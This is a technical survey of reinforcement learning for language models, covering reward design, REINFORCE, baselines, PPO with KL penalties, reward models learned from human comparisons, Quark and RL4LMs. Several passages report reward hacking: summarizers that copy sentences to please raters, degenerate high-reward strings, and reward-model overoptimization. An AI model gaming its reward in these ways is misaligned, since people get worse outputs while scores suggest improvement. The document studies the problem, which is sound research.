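# Reinforcement learning for fitting language models to a chosen reward, and the cost of updating their parameters

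## What it means to train a language model toward a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. For a language model, the action is a piece of text. The score can come from anything that can assign a number to a finished text, such as a human rater, a second model, a test suite or a word counter. Most of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write out the right answers beforehand. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly in this way, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Claude, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Nemotron among the models whose makers did the same.

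The usual method changes numbers stored inside the model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, so changing them takes a lot of hardware. The owners of many of the strongest models also do not release the numbers.

### Tokens, parameters and the probability of a text

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. There are often more than 50,000 possible tokens, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025). The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each possible token comes next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

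A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the result of this computation, and training means adjusting them. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Developers start with pretraining, in which they adjust the parameters on a vast amount of text so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token that actually came next. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, but not necessarily at answering questions. Lambert gives the example of a pretrained Llama model with 405 billion parameters and the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model of the same size with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

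Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $\theta$ is all the parameters. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, the answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. The product becomes tiny for long answers, so programmers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

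In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Ziegler and colleagues used a pretrained language model as their starting policy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and later work kept the term. The model's action is to choose the next token, given the text so far. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the usual reward scheme, in which every token before the last earns zero and the model receives the whole score when the answer is complete.

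### A reward for a support assistant

Suppose a firm sells home routers and wants an assistant that answers customers' questions correctly in under 60 words. It needs a reward function, meaning a rule, program or model that gives each finished answer a score. One version is

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\cdot \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 0.02\,e(y)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $e$ is the number of words beyond the 59 allowed. A correct answer of 45 words earns 1. A correct answer of 84 words is 25 over and earns 0.5. At 109 words the reward reaches zero, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. The word count is trivial to program. Most of the work hides in $c$, since someone has to build a checker that compares answers with the manual, or train a model to judge them, or pay people to do it.

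The firm multiplies the two parts to avoid favouring short wrong answers over longer correct ones. If it subtracted the length penalty from $c$ instead, a correct answer of 120 words would receive a reward of −0.22 and a wrong answer of five words would receive 0, so training would favour the wrong answer. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the reward's author did not intend. *HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening the reasoning of language models, also multiplies accuracy and length because naive length penalties encourage short wrong answers.

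Real reward functions differ in how they treat length. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a coding agent with four billion parameters, gives full reward up to a set number of tokens and then reduces it with the logarithm of the length. It applies this reduction only to runs that solved the task. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) handles a "less than" instruction by penalizing only the excess length, as the router firm does. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) subtracts a penalty for answers that are too short as well as too long, to let users set how many tokens the model uses for thinking.

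With the reward fixed, the objective is to find parameters that make its average as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[R(x,y)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the collection of customers' questions, and the average runs over those questions and the model's possible answers to them. The worse assistant can have the higher average. An assistant that is always brief but wrong one time in five scores 0.80, while one that is always right but always takes 70 words scores 0.78, though the firm would surely prefer the second. Halving the penalty to 0.01 per word reverses the order by raising the second score to 0.89, but somebody has to notice the problem before training starts, or at least before the assistant goes live.

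Developers commonly add one more term, the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This keeps the text fluent while the policy is trained to increase the reward.

### Prompting, example answers and scores

The firm has cheaper options than reinforcement learning. One is prompting, such as writing "answer correctly, in under 60 words" at the top of every conversation, which changes nothing inside the model. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, called prompting brittle and the control it offers limited, since small changes of wording can alter the result. They asked models for a sentence containing given keywords in a given order. GPT-3 succeeded 37% of the time, GPT-3.5 65% and GPT-4 85%. Explicit instructions often failed, but GPT-4 followed them more than twice as often as GPT-3, with no training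 by the user.

Length limits have a similar history. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that models often ignore length limits in prompts, and that summaries in early trials were up to five times too long until a reward based on token counts shortened them. However, the experiments used a model with half a billion parameters. A leading model of 2026 probably keeps to 60 words when told to, and for a firm that uses one, a prompt is more likely to fail on correctness than on length.

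Supervised fine-tuning is the second option. Staff write answers to a few hundred real questions, and training raises the probability of each token in those answers. If all the examples are short and correct, the model learns to be brief and picks up some of the content. Srivastava and Aggarwal write that supervised training can teach qualities such as factual reliability if the examples contain enough of them, but it doesn't optimize those qualities directly. An answer that tells the customer to unplug the router during an update may differ by a single token from an example that says not to, even though it gives the opposite advice.

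Lambert distinguishes training on examples, which updates the model per token, from reinforcement learning, which updates it at the level of the whole response. Lambert adds that a score can also mark responses to avoid, whereas an example only shows one to copy. The software takes a question and samples several answers from the current policy (each complete output is a rollout), and the reward function scores them. Suppose four answers to "how do I reset my router?" are a correct one of 45 words, a correct one of 84, a wrong one, and a correct but rambling one of 120. They score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The update changes the parameters slightly to make answers like the first more probable and answers like the last two less probable. The software then discards the four answers, samples new ones from the changed model, and repeats this over the whole set of questions, often many times.

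OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that ran this loop for customers, has an example similar to the router firm's. An assistant answers questions about a company's security policy with a label and an explanation. The customer supplies the reward function, called a grader, which in this example is 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation. The label is scored by exact match, and a second language model scores the explanation between 0 and 1. An answer with the wrong label can therefore still receive up to half the reward.

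The same guide says that a model can learn a task this way only if it sometimes succeeds and sometimes earns less than the maximum reward. If all four router answers had been wrong, they would all have scored zero, and there would have been no basis for favoring one over another. This is one reason developers usually do some supervised fine-tuning before introducing the reward. They also have reason to hesitate because, in Lambert's assessment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the reward, takes far more computing, data and time than simple supervised fine-tuning.

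### Why the score need not be differentiable

To train a model, the software calculates a derivative for every parameter, which is how much the quantity of interest would rise if that parameter rose a little, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. A word count seems poorly suited to this because text comes in whole tokens. Changing one parameter by a millionth will almost certainly leave the sampled answer and its word count the same, but with a larger change, a token will at some point switch and the count will jump. A customer's thumbs-up is even less suitable, since there is no formula to differentiate.

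The way out is that the parameters never enter the reward. For a single question, the expected reward is a sum over all possible answers:

$$\sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The reward for each text is a fixed number, so the parameters affect the expected reward only through the probabilities, which vary smoothly. Suppose the model could give only two answers, the 45-word one with probability $p$ and the 84-word one with probability $1-p$, and that their rewards were 1 and 0.5. The expected reward would be $p + 0.5(1-p)$, or $0.5 + 0.5p$. This rises steadily with $p$, whether the rewards came from a formula, a compiler or a customer.

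No computer can carry out the full sum, because with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{282}$ texts of exactly 60 tokens. Training therefore estimates the direction of improvement from a handful of sampled answers, which is why the loop begins with sampling. Researchers call the resulting update a policy gradient. This method works with any score, but its estimates are noisy. A single number for a 60-token answer does not show which tokens contributed to it, so the software needs many samples to find out.

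### Who can reach the parameters

The loop described so far requires changing the model, which the person who wants the training often can't do. Their options depend on whether the model's owner exposes the full parameters, the token probabilities, or only text.

Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), use the older terms white-box, grey-box and black-box for roughly these levels, though their grey-box category also includes other limited information about a model's inner workings. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), point out that the levels are strictly ordered, since anyone who has the parameters can compute the token probabilities, which give more information than the text alone.

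If the router firm has the model's full parameters, as it can with open-weight models, which anyone can download, it can run the whole loop on its own or rented machines. If it has only token probabilities, it cannot change the model, but it can influence each choice of token, for instance by making the answer more likely to end as the count nears 60. If it has only text, it can ask for ten answers, score them and send the best, or keep rewriting the prompt until the scores improve. Closed models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service, provide either token probabilities or just text. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the most powerful models of its time as closed models that users could only query.

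The middle level has become less dependable. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows developers how to print the log probability of each chosen token, along with the other candidates. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt found that this still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but no longer worked on the newer models. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the change was intended for the whole 3.X series. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* covers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service run on Claude, and it marks requests for token probabilities as "Ignored".

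OpenAI's practice is less clear, and the evidence comes from users' posts. A contributor to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reported that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, had not returned token probabilities since o1-preview. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* a user got probabilities from GPT-5.4 in tests with the reasoning effort set to none, though only for the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which is a small part of a list of 50,000.

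Cen and Alur use the term "fine-tuning access" for a training service like OpenAI's, where the customer supplies data or a grader and the owner updates the parameters without ever showing them to the customer. This kind of access doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels.

Lu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that reinforcement learning is general and flexible and lets a model learn from whatever reward a user wants. But they argued that it is out of reach for the broader community because it requires access to a model's parameters and changes to them, and in the most advanced models, such as GPT-4, these "can be extremely large or inaccessible". They proposed training a small model to adjust the token probabilities of a large one whose parameters stay fixed. This did not help with GPT-4 either, because at the time it returned only text, without token probabilities.

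The claim combines two obstacles, cost and lack of permission, and either can occur without the other. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, so the only obstacle is the cost of training a model with 671 billion parameters. A small closed model might be cheap to train, but its owner might not allow it. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware can lower the cost over the years, whereas permission is a business decision that an owner can reverse at short notice.

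Lu and colleagues qualify "flexible" too, noting that the user's goal has to be expressible as a number. The router firm can easily count words and can check correctness with some effort. If it also wanted customers to feel listened to, it would first have to find a way to score that.

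## 2015 to 2020: from imitating texts to rewarding them

Translation and summarization researchers were training models on rewards years before ChatGPT. Until then, they had trained their systems to imitate human texts by making each next word of the text more probable. But they judged a finished translation system on whole translations, usually with a score called BLEU. BLEU measures the share of an output's words and short phrases, up to four words long, that also occur in a human reference translation, and it is lower for outputs that are too short. For summaries they used ROUGE. One version, ROUGE-2, measures the share of the reference's pairs of adjacent words that appear in the output.

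Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) identified two problems with this arrangement in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, the model was trained only to continue text written by people, but in use it had to continue its own text, including its mistakes, so errors accumulated. They called this exposure bias. Second, the training did not optimize for BLEU or ROUGE, because these scores apply only to complete texts and have no gradient.

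Other researchers had already tried to fix exposure bias with Data as Demonstrator, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but keeps the reference's next word as the target. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the flaw with the reference "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", its next target is still the reference's fifth word, so training pushes it to write "walk" again. A reward avoids this problem because it applies to the text the model wrote.

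### The REINFORCE policy gradient

Ranzato and colleagues estimated the gradient of the expected reward with REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The derivation takes two lines. As the parameters never enter the reward, the derivative applies only to the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

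This sum still runs over every possible text. However, the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, so $\nabla p$ can be replaced by $p\,\nabla \log p$:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so the software can sample one answer and compute the expression in brackets to get an estimate that is correct on average. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) call this substitution the log-derivative trick in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

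Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the update for one sampled answer is

$$R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Imitation uses nearly the same expression as REINFORCE, but with a human text instead of a sampled one and a weight of 1 instead of the reward. So REINFORCE in effect trains the model to imitate its own outputs, weighting each by its reward.

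In a simple example, a model can give only two answers to a question. The first has a probability of 0.8 and earns a reward of 0, and the second has a probability of 0.2 and earns 1. The model computes these probabilities from numbers called logits, by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the two logits are the parameters, the gradient of the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the second logit and −0.16 for the first. A step of size 1 raises the second logit by 0.16 and lowers the first by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of the second answer by $e^{0.32}$. Those odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.344, and the answer's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.256.

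That is the expected step, but an actual run updates from samples. Four times in five it draws the first answer, which gets no reward and leaves the logits unchanged. One time in five it draws the second answer, and the second logit rises by 0.8. The average rise is 0.16, which matches the expected step, but each individual step is either 0 or 0.8.

### Baselines

The noise gets much worse if the rewards are large. Suppose both rewards are 10 higher, so the answers get 10 and 11. The second answer is still better by the same amount. But four times out of five the software draws the first answer, which now gets a large reward, and the update lowers the second logit by 2. In the remaining fifth of cases, the update raises it by 8.8. The average change is still 0.16, but four out of five updates move the logit in the wrong direction.

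The remedy is to subtract a number $b$, called a baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average update alone, because probabilities always sum to 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\,\nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

The natural choice is the average reward, 10.2 in this case. Subtracting it gives −0.2 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second. Drawing the first raises the second logit by 0.04, and drawing the second raises it by 0.64. Both steps are in the right direction, and the average step is again 0.16.

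Subtracting a baseline also allows the update to make an answer with a reward of zero less likely. The router firm's four sampled answers scored 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, an average of 0.375. Subtracting that average gives 0.625, 0.125, −0.375 and −0.375, so the update makes the last two answers less likely. GRPO, a later method, takes its baseline from a group of samples in a similar way. Ranzato and colleagues drew only one sample per input and instead trained a small linear model to predict the future reward from the network's internal state at each word.

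### The 2015 experiments

Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE alone to converge in a reasonable time when they started from an untrained model. With about 10,000 words to choose from at each step, a random ten-word text almost never resembles the reference, so nearly all the rewards are zero.

They therefore started with imitation and introduced the reward gradually, in a procedure they named MIXER. For headlines of up to 15 words, they first trained the model by imitation for 20 passes through the data. For the next five passes, the model imitated the first 13 words and wrote the last two itself, and REINFORCE updated it on those two. Every five passes, the model wrote two more of the words itself, until it wrote the entire headline. By the time REINFORCE took over, the model was in effect choosing among about 50 words at each step.

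The team tested this on three tasks, with networks that are tiny by present standards. One wrote headlines from the first sentences of news articles, with about 179,000 training pairs. Another translated German subtitles of TED talks into English, with about 153,000 sentences, and the third captioned photographs. MIXER beat imitation on all three:

- In headline writing, the ROUGE-2 score rose from 13.01 to 16.22.
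- In translation, BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73.
- In captioning, BLEU rose from 27.8 to 29.16.

Most of the gain in translation could have come from letting the model continue its own words rather than from the reward, because Data as Demonstrator, which has no reward for whole texts, reached 20.12. In headline writing, the same method scored 12.18, worse than plain imitation, so the evidence that the reward helped is much stronger there.

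The headline model also improved on whichever score the researchers chose as the reward. With BLEU as the reward, it scored 9.32 on BLEU, against 8.16 for imitation alone. It scored only 5.80 on BLEU when the reward was ROUGE, which is worse than imitation alone.

Beam search is an alternative that leaves the parameters unchanged. It keeps several candidate sentences open during generation and returns the most probable one. It improved every model, but in two of the three tasks, imitation-trained models with beam search still scored below MIXER without it. Searching with ten candidates also made generation at least ten times slower.

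### The dispute over translation

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that reinforcement learning had trouble improving on later, stronger translation systems. It adds that Wu and colleagues gained BLEU points with it in 2016, but human evaluators did not find the translations better.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward was responsible for the improvement. They trained a German-English system by imitation, then continued with REINFORCE using BLEU as the reward, and the BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

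Choshen and colleagues' explanation was that the training strengthens the preferences the model already has, which they called the peakiness effect. The two-answer example shows how this can happen. If both answers earn 1, the expected update is zero. But the software draws the likelier answer four times in five, and each of those draws makes it likelier still, while only the occasional draw of the other answer undoes this. Over a short run, the words the model already ranks highest tend to gain probability regardless of merit. Choshen and colleagues measured the effect in the constant-reward simulations and in the translation system trained on BLEU. They also found that the system stopped learning when they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, although this should have helped if the reward was useful.

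They also argued that reinforcement learning was slow. In a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model, one token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned nothing. REINFORCE made the best token the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed in a million steps. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. So reinforcement learning could fix errors where the right token already ranked near the top, but probably few others.

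Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with experiments in two settings. In the first, they rewarded a model for translating the same kind of text it was originally trained on, TED talks. They too found little to gain here. The best method added about half a BLEU point, and a constant reward added practically nothing. In the second, they trained a model on a different corpus and then rewarded it for translating TED talks. Plain REINFORCE raised the BLEU score from 20.35 to 22.62, and subtracting an average-reward baseline raised it to 24.53. Minimum risk training, a related method, reached 27.08 with five samples per sentence. The constant reward brought no notable improvement, even after they lowered the learning rate to help it.

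The constant reward did make the model's choices more peaked in the new domain, and it raised the probability of the most likely token more than any informative reward did. If peakiness were what raised BLEU, this model should have had the highest score.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's reply to the claim that the reward hardly matters is convincing, because Choshen and colleagues had taken the sentences for reinforcement learning from the same corpus as the original training, which left little to learn from the reward. Choshen and colleagues' point about the starting model is harder to dismiss. Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that sampling less likely tokens more often moves some correct tokens up from the lowest ranks, but they agreed that all these methods would fail without a trained model to start from. In their new domain, ordinary imitation of reference translations scored 29.38, better than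 training with any reward, so a reward is most useful when no such references are available.

### PPO and the KL penalty

By 2019 the starting models were much better because pretraining on large amounts of general text had become standard. The update rule had also changed. Sampling is slow because the model writes each answer token by token, so using each batch of answers for several updates saves time. After the first update, however, the answers come from an earlier version of the policy, and large steps based on them can damage the model.

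Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how much the software can gain from any one batch. For each token it computes the ratio $w_t$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the software sampled it. It also computes an advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the outcome was than a baseline predicted. The quantity to maximize is

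$$\min\bigl(w_t A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2. A token that had probability 0.2 and a positive advantage then adds to the objective until its probability reaches 0.24. Beyond that the expression is flat, the gradient is zero, and further passes over the same batch have no reason to raise it. The REINFORCE step in the two-answer example, from 0.2 to 0.256, would have gone past this limit. For a token with a negative advantage, the incentive to lower its probability ends at 0.16. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient that corrects the mistake remains.

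The limit is soft because tokens share parameters, so an update meant for one token can carry another past its bound. The limit also resets with each batch, so over thousands of batches the policy can drift arbitrarily far from the starting model. A separate KL penalty counters this drift.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, uses both. The penalty changes the reward to

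$$R'(x,y) \;=\; R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become more probable than it was at the start loses some of its reward. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, from which the penalty has its name. It is zero if the models agree and positive otherwise.

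This objective has an exact solution. Define a new set of probabilities $p^*$ by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and dividing by the total, $Z$, so that they sum to 1:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the average of $R'$ and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\bigl[R'(x,y)\bigr] \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta,\,p^*)$$

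The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which means when the policy equals $p^*$.

For two answers with starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, rewards of 0 and 1, and $\beta$ = 0.5, the multipliers are $e^0$ = 1 and $e^2$ ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.9 and 0.739, and dividing by their sum gives the second answer a probability of about 0.45. This optimal policy has an expected reward minus penalty of about 0.25, compared with 0.1 for the unchanged model. A policy that always gave the second answer would score −0.15, because its penalty of 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15 exceeds the full reward of 1.

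Under the formula, two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, so the model's habits survive wherever the reward doesn't distinguish between answers. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. In the example, training can multiply the odds of a perfect answer over a worthless one by at most 7.39. This limit rises quickly as $\beta$ shrinks. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles, and at that value a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

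Nobody can use the formula directly to generate text, because $Z$ is a sum over all possible answers. Ziegler and colleagues approximated it in a small test by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. Their trained policies fell well short of the optimum after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. The approximation works only while the policy stays near its starting point, because further away the best answers are so rare in the starting model that sampling would almost never find them.

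Without the penalty, a policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write cheerful fiction produced strings that apparently earned a high reward, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

### Rewards learned from human choices

BLEU compares a text with a reference translation, and a word count follows a simple rule, but neither can measure how vivid prose is. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge texts, but reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people can give, about two million in their main runs. They therefore trained a second language model to predict the human judgments and used its predictions as the reward.

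People saw four outputs for the same prompt and picked the best. The team had tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found them hard to use, as good raters differed in their scales and drifted over time. A reward model has to turn such choices into numbers. In the simplest case, with two outputs, the usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring $y_a$ to $y_b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

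$$P(y_a \text{ preferred to } y_b) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b))}}$$

The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the text's score. When two texts have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will choose either one is 50%. If one text scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

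The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and 5,000 human choices were enough to train it to continue passages of fiction. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was positive sentiment and 86% when it was vivid description. For positive sentiment, they also preferred it 77% of the time to a model whose reward came from a classifier of Amazon reviews, so a few thousand direct judgments worked better than a ready-made score for something similar. Training with 20,000 choices brought no clear further benefit.

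Summarization went less well, although the main results looked better. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, raters preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news. The model had learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came whole from the article. Copying kept the summaries accurate (29 of 30 news summaries, against 19 of 30 for a model trained on examples), and raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were just checking for copied sentences because it was quick. This is an early case of reward hacking, and much of the problem came from the human data. On the Reddit task, raters chose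 the same summary as the researchers 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 61% agreement among the researchers themselves.

A programming error in the same project reversed the sign of both terms of the objective, the reward and the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the model toward text that people would rate lowest, while the penalty still kept that text fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text while the researchers slept.

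In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the Reddit posts again, with better data and larger models. They sent comparisons to the raters in large batches instead of continuously, trained the raters with detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 pairwise comparisons of summaries and trained policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters with PPO and a KL penalty.

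People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the references. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, but its summaries were also longer, which may partly explain the preference. After a correction for length, people still preferred its summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

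The rewards must have changed which tokens the model ranked first. In the final comparisons, every model wrote its most probable token at each step, so sharpening, which only makes those tokens more probable, would have left the summaries unchanged. We can't tell from this result how far down the new top tokens had ranked before training.

The references set a low standard because they were one-line summaries by the Reddit users who had written the posts. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested the obvious alternative of spending the same money on excellent example summaries and training on those. The advantage they found is therefore only over imitating Reddit users' summaries.

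In a test with an earlier version of the learned reward model, the team gradually weakened the KL penalty. Human raters found that the summaries improved at first, then got worse with further optimization. The predicted score kept rising, until the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the better version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges chose it 76% of the time. The learned reward still matched human judgments better than ROUGE, which agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models and about 50%, or chance level, on pairs from the models trained with human feedback.

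The project took thousands of hours of human labeling, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, or the work of 320 graphics processors for a day. Training took this much computation partly because the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and the value model each had 6.7 billion parameters. The value model predicts the reward to expect from a partial summary, and it had replaced Ranzato's small linear predictor as the source of the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues had let the policy and the value model share parameters, but Stiennon and colleagues separated them because early updates to the value model could damage the policy. PPO therefore had to update both of these models while also running the reward and reference models.

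## From 2022: one procedure for many objectives, and its dependence on the reward

OpenAI's 2020 summarization project had a single objective. From 2022, researchers published simpler or more general procedures. They showed how flexible the method is by changing the reward and almost nothing else.

### Quark: sorting texts by reward

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, set out to rid GPT-2 of habits such as insults and repetition. Instead of a policy gradient, they used ordinary imitation of the model's own texts, sorted by reward:

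1. The software samples a continuation for each training prompt and scores it.
2. It sorts the scored texts and cuts the list into equal bands, usually five. Each band gets its own label, a new token that goes in front of the prompt.
3. It trains the model to reproduce the texts of every band, each after its band's label.
4. It samples new continuations with the best band's label in front, adds them to the pool, sorts the whole pool again and returns to step 3.

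In use, the software puts the best label in front of every prompt. For a text $y$ from band $k$, with label $r_k$, step 3 maximizes

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\bigr)$$

The first term is imitation, and the second is a KL penalty, which the software computes over all possible next tokens at each position rather than only the sampled one.

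The reward affects training only through the sorting. Multiplying every reward by 100 would not change the bands, so Quark needs no baseline and no value model to predict one.

Training on the low bands keeps the text varied. When the team trained on the best band alone, the share of validation prompts that led to a toxic text fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but the variety of two-word sequences fell by almost half. Perplexity also rose from 12.7 to 21.9. It measures how improbable a text is under a second language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

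The team applied the same procedure to three kinds of habit:

| Aim | Source of the reward | Measure | Without reward | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text | Google's Perspective toxicity score | Prompts with a toxic text among 25 samples | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Positive text after negative prompts | Sentiment classifier | Positive continuations | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Negative text after positive prompts | Same classifier, opposite aim | Positive continuations | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |
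| Less repetition | Share of unique word sequences | Repeated two-word sequences | 69.2% | not tested | 39.9% |

The toxicity and sentiment figures overstate the improvement from both methods, because the same program supplied the reward and measured the results. Human raters saw a smaller change. They judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied on the kind of prompt used in training, with each judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons, though Quark did better on story prompts. Quark therefore seems to have matched PPO on toxicity with a simpler procedure, but not clearly beaten it.

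An older method, unlikelihood training, reduced repetition more than Quark alone, leaving 24.1% of two-word sequences repeated. It directly lowers the probability of tokens that repeat earlier text, which is possible because this particular objective has a derivative. Combining the two methods lowered the figure to 18.8%.

### One library, seven tasks

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) introduced RL4LMs, a software library that let users choose a reward from 16 metrics or add their own. They tested it on GRUE, a benchmark of seven tasks that include translation, summarization, dialogue and continuing a film review in a positive tone. The models were small, with 117 million or 220 million parameters. Where a task had several metrics, the team trained a separate model on each one. The task of writing a sentence that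 contains a given set of words had six runs that differed only in the reward.

On the automatic metrics, imitation followed by reward training scored better than imitation alone on six of the seven tasks. Human raters found it better on only three of the five tasks they judged. The team suspected that some models had exploited the metrics in ways that only people noticed.

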